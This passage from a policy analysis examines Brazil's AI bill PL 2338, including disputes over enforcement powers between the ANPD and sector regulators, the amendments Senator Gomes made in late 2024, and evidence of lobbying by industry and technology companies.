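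The disagreement is over what happens when two regulators have a claim to the same case. CNI wants the central authority only to coordinate, sector regulators to write technical rules and carry out inspections, and sector rules to prevail over general ones. The 36 organisations behind the undated letter also oppose a central regulator with powers to make rules and impose penalties, which they say would add bureaucracy and weaken the protection of rights. CNI is particularly worried about double penalties, a plausible concern given that Gomes had rejected several amendments meant to stop penalties from accumulating.

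Steibel warned the Chamber of fragmentation, and his slides show how it could arise. One article makes sector regulators responsible for the technical aspects of high-risk AI. Another has the ANPD set criteria for impact assessments, following guidelines from Cria. A third has the ANPD and the other members decide together when to simplify the duties on general-purpose AI. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot to help doctors with diagnosis could be subject to all three. Steibel would add a rule to Article 1 that sector regulators prevail in their own fields, and would limit the ANPD's residual powers to matters within its remit. He also listed market concentration as a risk, which is one reason he proposes exemptions for startups.

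Data Privacy Brasil sees the same conflict of powers but proposes the opposite solution. It wants the ANPD to set parameters and guidelines that sector regulators must follow, and to have the final administrative say on interpreting the law. Otherwise, it argues, regulators will produce a growing number of contradictory rules, and companies will not know which to obey. The group also wants to stop sector regulators from setting their own rules for carrying out impact assessments. That would help with one of industry's complaints, because a company working in both health and insurance could use a single method.

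These proposals deal with different problems. Letting sector rules prevail would help a bank that receives conflicting instructions from the central bank and the ANPD. It would not help a software firm that sells the same product to banks, hospitals and telecoms operators, because the firm would have to follow different rules for each. A stronger ANPD would help the software firm, but might subject the bank to general rules that suit its business badly.

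Palma proposes dividing the work more clearly. The ANPD would make general rules that bind everyone, and sector regulators would make specific rules within them. To prevent clashes, the regulators would publish a joint agenda of planned rules, make some decisions together and follow a set procedure for resolving disputes. She would treat "guidelines" as recommendations, which would give the ANPD less power than her client proposed. This arrangement comes closest to meeting both sides' concerns, but it depends on cooperation between regulators that can't give each other orders.

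Palma also doubts that fines alone would make companies comply. She writes that Brazilian authorities detect few violations and collect a very small share of the fines they impose. Federal agencies have therefore turned to agreements in which a company invests in something of public benefit instead of paying. The Senate text allows regulators to reach agreements with AI companies to correct irregularities, which could make enforcement cheaper for both regulators and companies. How strict the law is in practice would also depend heavily on how well regulators negotiate.

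### The government's bill on enforcement

The design had a constitutional weakness, because only the executive may propose laws that give new duties to its own bodies, and PL 2338 came from a senator. A company could have asked the courts to strike down the ANPD's new powers. If it had won, the law's duties would have had no coordinator to enforce them. In December 2025 the government therefore sent Congress PL 6237/2025, a separate bill on AI governance.

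The government's bill, PL 6237, mostly repeats the Senate text on the ANPD. According to CGI.br, it gives the agency the same power to issue general guidance and makes it the residual regulator, responsible for activities that have no sector regulator. In the Senate text this role covers economic activities, but PL 6237 extends it to "economic and social activities" and expressly mentions AI models as well as applications. The ANPD could then supervise AI in, for example, a charity that sells nothing.

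CGI.br responded by offering its technical expertise and asking to join a committee on AI regulation and innovation within the new structure. Brasscom's list of priority bills for 2026 includes a position on PL 2338 but omits PL 6237. CNI and Data Privacy Brasil had set out their views on enforcement before the government acted. CNI's demand for a central authority that only coordinates is hard to reconcile with the ANPD's residual powers in either bill. Data Privacy Brasil has less reason to object, since it left those powers untouched in its own redraft, but PL 6237 alone would not give the ANPD the final word that the association wants.

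## Who changed the text, and who was heard

Several provisions that the two sides now dispute took shape in the last two weeks before the Senate vote. Senator Gomes presented one revised text on 28 November 2024 and another on 3 December, which the committee approved two days later. By then senators had filed 198 amendments. The Senate's papers name the senator behind most of the amendments Gomes discussed and usually explain why Gomes accepted or rejected them. They rarely identify the companies or campaigners who asked for a change, so the evidence of who those were is much weaker.

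### The changes of late 2024

Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the preliminary assessment, but Gomes refused because he considered it important for working out a system's risk. Instead, his November text changed it from a legal duty to optional good practice. He presented this as part of his response to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, but by his own summary, her amendment dealt mainly with health care and asked only for a quicker way to accept assessments by foreign authorities. It is unclear who wanted the larger change. Gomes later told the committee that he had loosened the rules on assessments "considerably" to respect and encourage economic freedom, according to the transcript of its final meeting, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

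It is harder to trace who weakened the worker protections. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supports the November text despite "setbacks" for workers' fundamental rights and for the protection against automation that the constitution promises. It attributes the removal of worker protections to a request from CNI. The Senate's papers do not confirm this, but they show that Senator Izalci Lucas proposed deleting several provisions on work, including the one that classes software for hiring and managing staff as high risk. Gomes kept that provision. He first recorded Lucas's amendment as partly accepted, then corrected this to a rejection.

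Gomes also rejected amendments that would have strengthened workers' position. One, from Mecias de Jesus, would have guaranteed human review of automated decisions that affect workers' rights and required companies to take steps to prevent abuses. Gomes said the bill should offer minimum guarantees and leave the government to develop its policy on work. Senator Humberto Costa objected that people who work through apps already lose their jobs without knowing why. Rejecting the amendments suited employers, but the claim that CNI asked for this comes from an opponent of CNI.

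The evidence is better for recommendation systems. The November text listed them as high-risk, and Gomes removed them from the list in December, citing amendments by Senators Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas. He said the old wording was too generic and could have undesirable effects on important sectors and freedom of expression.

He also made it harder for regulators to put these systems back. In November he had added freedom of expression to the criteria for classing new uses as high risk, to give that right more prominence. A week later, again citing free expression, he deleted the whole criterion, which also covered risks to democracy and to the integrity of information. Rogério had argued that a rule about the reliability of information would let the government set up a "ministry of truth".

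Núcleo, a Brazilian news site that covers technology, published two conflicting accounts of Rogério's part in this. On 5 December, *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024) reported that Gomes had rejected Rogério's amendment on free expression but acknowledged its influence. Six days later, *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024) reported that Gomes had accepted an amendment from Rogério that took recommendation systems off the high-risk list.

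The Senate transcript settles the matter in favour of the second account. Two separate amendments were involved:

- Gomes accepted number 157 in full, and it became Article 77, which leaves the regulation of online content to other laws. This is the amendment that Núcleo described as rejected.
- He accepted number 153 in part, and used it to remove recommendation systems from the high-risk list.

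The mistake may have come from three other amendments on risk categories (166, 170 and 186). Gomes rejected them but said he had taken them into account when improving the text, and the first Núcleo article quotes from that passage.

Rogério (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, justified amendment 157 by arguing that under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights only a law can restrict expression, so regulators should not do it through their own rules. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said he wanted to debate both amendments again in the full Senate, but the Senate text keeps both changes.

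Of the changes to the text, it is least clear who prompted the narrowing of the ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. On 28 November, after Senator Alessandro Vieira had asked for stronger protection of children, Gomes introduced a ban on any system that made such material possible, whatever its developer intended. Five days later he limited it to systems with that purpose, and in his explanation he cited no amendment as the reason. Núcleo reported that technology companies and their allies had fought these restrictions, arguing that they could damage recommendation algorithms and limit free expression. Its sources had taken part in the revision or witnessed it, but spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Their account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

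### What industry did not win

Industry lost on two of its main demands. Gomes kept the high-risk list open, arguing in part that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were not on it, which could hurt Brazilian industry. But companies won a concession when he accepted part of an amendment by Mecias de Jesus that strengthens regulators' duty to justify each addition to the list.

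The committee also kept the copyright chapter. It accepted one amendment and parts of seven others, but preserved the protection that creators wanted. Their campaign was highly visible. Rodrigues told the meeting about a letter of support from some of Brazil's best-known artists, including the musicians Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque and the actor Fernanda Torres. Even Rogério said he agreed with protecting creators. He wanted the rules in the copyright law instead, but did not press his amendment in the committee after people he knew raised the subject with him.

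Gomes also rejected several smaller requests. He turned down an amendment that would have given employers' confederations seats in the SIA, because the system coordinates public bodies and does not represent economic sectors. Another would have created duty-free zones for AI data centres, but he feared that tax-free imports would harm Brazilian equipment makers.

Núcleo reported that Gomes also rejected proposals from the development ministry, which wanted more legal certainty for investors, although the government's official position was that regulators should be able to add high-risk uses. The ministry told Núcleo that CNI had also taken its suggestions directly to the Senate, and that the proposals "were not fully accepted".

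Before the committee voted, Gomes thanked organisations that had supported his work and the published text, including Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, broadcasters and CDR. He said CNI had indicated "convergence" with the text and made recommendations. Both camps had therefore accepted a good deal of the compromise. CDR may not have approved of the December changes, however, since Gomes did not say which version each group had endorsed.

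### The evidence of lobbying

To find out who was in the building when Gomes made the last changes, Núcleo asked the Senate for the names of visitors to the sessions of 3 to 5 December. The Senate's security department refused, saying the names were personal data, although the Chamber answers similar requests. People who worked in the Senate or followed the committee told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, said on the record that CNI had significant influence on the bill. His association also blames CNI for the loss of worker protections, so his claim and the association's are not independent.

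Journalists have found firmer evidence on other bills. In *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025), the investigative news agency Agência Pública used hidden data in official documents to identify a lobbyist as the author of at least 12 amendment suggestions. She worked for the Digital Citizenship Institute, a body funded by technology associations and now called Conselho Digital. *Brazil*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, reports that Intercept Brasil traced two amendments to the child protection bill back to a Meta lobbyist. These cases make the claims about PL 2338 more credible, but Núcleo's two articles offer no comparable proof about Rogério's amendments.

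The companies defend lobbying in general terms. Conselho Digital told Agência Pública that every person, organisation or company has a right to take part in lawmaking, and that elected legislators are responsible for judging what they hear. In replies published by CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, Meta said it contributes to discussions that may affect the company or its users, and Google said it reports its contacts with officials openly, in line with local rules. Google's assurance is weak because Brazil has no lobbying law and, as Agência Pública points out, companies do not have to register whom they meet or what they discuss.

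SOMO, citing data from CLIP and Agência Pública, says large technology companies held 1,850 lobbying meetings in Brazil between 2019 and 2025. The figure covers every subject, so it cannot measure lobbying on PL 2338, and SOMO uses it to discuss bills on fake news and child protection. SOMO also describes the total as one meeting every two working days, but those seven years contain about 1,750 working days, which would make it slightly more than one a day. Either the total or the rate must be wrong. In their own project, the journalists counted 2,977 acts of influence across ten countries and the European Union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If SOMO's total counts the same thing, more than 60% of those acts took place in Brazil.

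*How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers' Positions on AI Rules*, by the Brazilian fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos, found that lobbyists for large technology companies visited the Chamber at least 83 times between 20 May 2025, when the special commission on AI began work, and October. It concludes that members of the commission acted in the companies' favour after receiving them. The order of events suggests that the visits influenced them, but lobbyists also tend to visit politicians who already agree with them.

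### Who spoke at the Chamber's hearings

The special commission's work plan promised balanced debates with many points of view. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) classified the outside speakers at 11 hearings between 10 June and 30 September 2025 and found that the largest share came from the private sector.

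The study's headline figures average the shares at each hearing, so a hearing with five speakers counts as much as one with eight. The published shares add up to only 97.4% because the 15% given for academia is too low. Averaging the shares in the study's tables gives 17.6%. Counting the 71 speakers named in the tables produces slightly different shares but the same ranking.

| Sector | Published average | Recalculated average | Share of named speakers | Average without the two copyright hearings |
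|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% | 33.1% | 33.8% | 36.0% |
| Government | 27.7% | 27.7% | 29.6% | 31.6% |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 13.0% |
| Academia | 15% | 17.6% | 16.9% | 19.3% |

Civil society's share depends heavily on the two hearings about copyright, where it supplied six of the ten speakers. Several of the six represented organisations with commercial interests, such as Pró-Música Brasil (record companies) and SNEL (book publishers). At the other nine hearings, civil society averaged 13% of speakers. It had no speaker at four of them, including the one on national competitiveness and both on infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes.

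Some of the study's classifications are doubtful. The telecoms association Conexis appears as private in the list of participants but as civil society in the table for 16 September. If it is private, civil society had no speaker at five hearings. The tables also seem to leave out a hearing. Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025) records a session on 10 September that Ribeiro attended as rapporteur and at which the government's secretary for digital policy spoke. None of the guests it names is in the study's list.

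Data Privacy Brasil, which published the study, is a party to the debate, and its director, Bruno Bioni, was one of the speakers. According to a disclaimer in the study, it does not express the association's position. The speakers are listed by name, so others can check the totals. The researchers chose not to test whether groups that call themselves civil society were independent of companies, though they acknowledged public criticism on this point. Such a test could only have lowered civil society's share.

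CDR made a harsher complaint in an open letter of 10 December 2025 with 49 signatories, among them Data Privacy Brasil, unions, artists' associations and a street vendors' movement. According to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025), the signatories counted only one member of a civil society organisation at the hearing of 10 June. Rodrigues and colleagues counted two among the six speakers because their study treats the Brazilian Computing Society, a scientific association, as civil society. The signatories also noted that the hearing had only one woman and no black or indigenous speakers. They asked for an equal, or at least balanced, number of speakers from each sector, and for time to study Ribeiro's report before any vote.

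However, speaking time at public hearings is a poor guide to influence. Academics and campaigners get a few minutes each, while a company can also visit deputies in their offices.

### Contacts with the rapporteur and pressure from the United States

While the hearings were still going on, Ribeiro met several companies that the law would affect. A Brazilian diplomatic cable, Consbras São Francisco's *Comissão especial sobre IA* (2025), describes a visit to San Francisco and Silicon Valley from 22 to 25 September 2025 by Ribeiro, the commission's chair Luísa Canziani and its vice-chair Adriana Ventura. A free-market group in Congress sent the delegation, which met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and visited Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia, xAI and Palantir. Managers from the Brazilian banks BTG Pactual and Itaú joined parts of the programme.

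Not all the companies asked for a weaker AI law. Apple did not object to PL 2338 but complained about a separate bill on digital markets. Palantir mostly presented its work for Brazilian government agencies. When the delegation asked for Anthropic's view, the company suggested that the law focus on gaps that no existing agency covers, a position close to CNI's preference for sector regulators. But it also recommended safeguards for the most advanced models and compulsory *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, before a company sells it. The consul said that writing such requirements into Brazilian law would not keep these companies out or harm local startups. Members of Congress found a meeting with the startup Credo AI, which discussed audits and transparency, particularly useful for revising the bill.

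The cable is good evidence of access and of what diplomats thought worth reporting, but it cannot show whether Ribeiro changed his mind. The trip was not the first of its kind. *Respostas à reportagem sobre comitiva de IA da Frente Parlamentar* (2024), by the Frente Parlamentar pelo Brasil Competitivo, a caucus in Congress, describes a 2024 visit to the United States to study AI regulation, which included meetings with the executive branch, legislators and think tanks. The caucus said the initiative was its own.

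Companies have also approached the bill's likely opponents. On 2 April 2025, two days before Motta ordered the special commission, Meta's lobbyists met former president Jair Bolsonaro in Brasília. According to Agência Pública, they explained their objections to several bills, including some on AI. Senators Rogério and Gomes both belong to Bolsonaro's Liberal Party but have taken different positions on how far the law should go.

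Pressure from the US government has been more open, but its connection to PL 2338 is looser. In July 2025, President Donald Trump announced higher tariffs on Brazilian goods and an investigation into Brazil's trade practices. Viana (2025), in *A report shows that Trump's move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech's interests*, linked the threat to the CCIA, a US trade group whose funders include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Such a threat gives deputies a reason to avoid any law that American technology companies dislike, but it does not show that the US government asked for a particular change to the AI bill. Any effect of pressure from the US government or the companies on the Chamber's version would first appear in Ribeiro's report.
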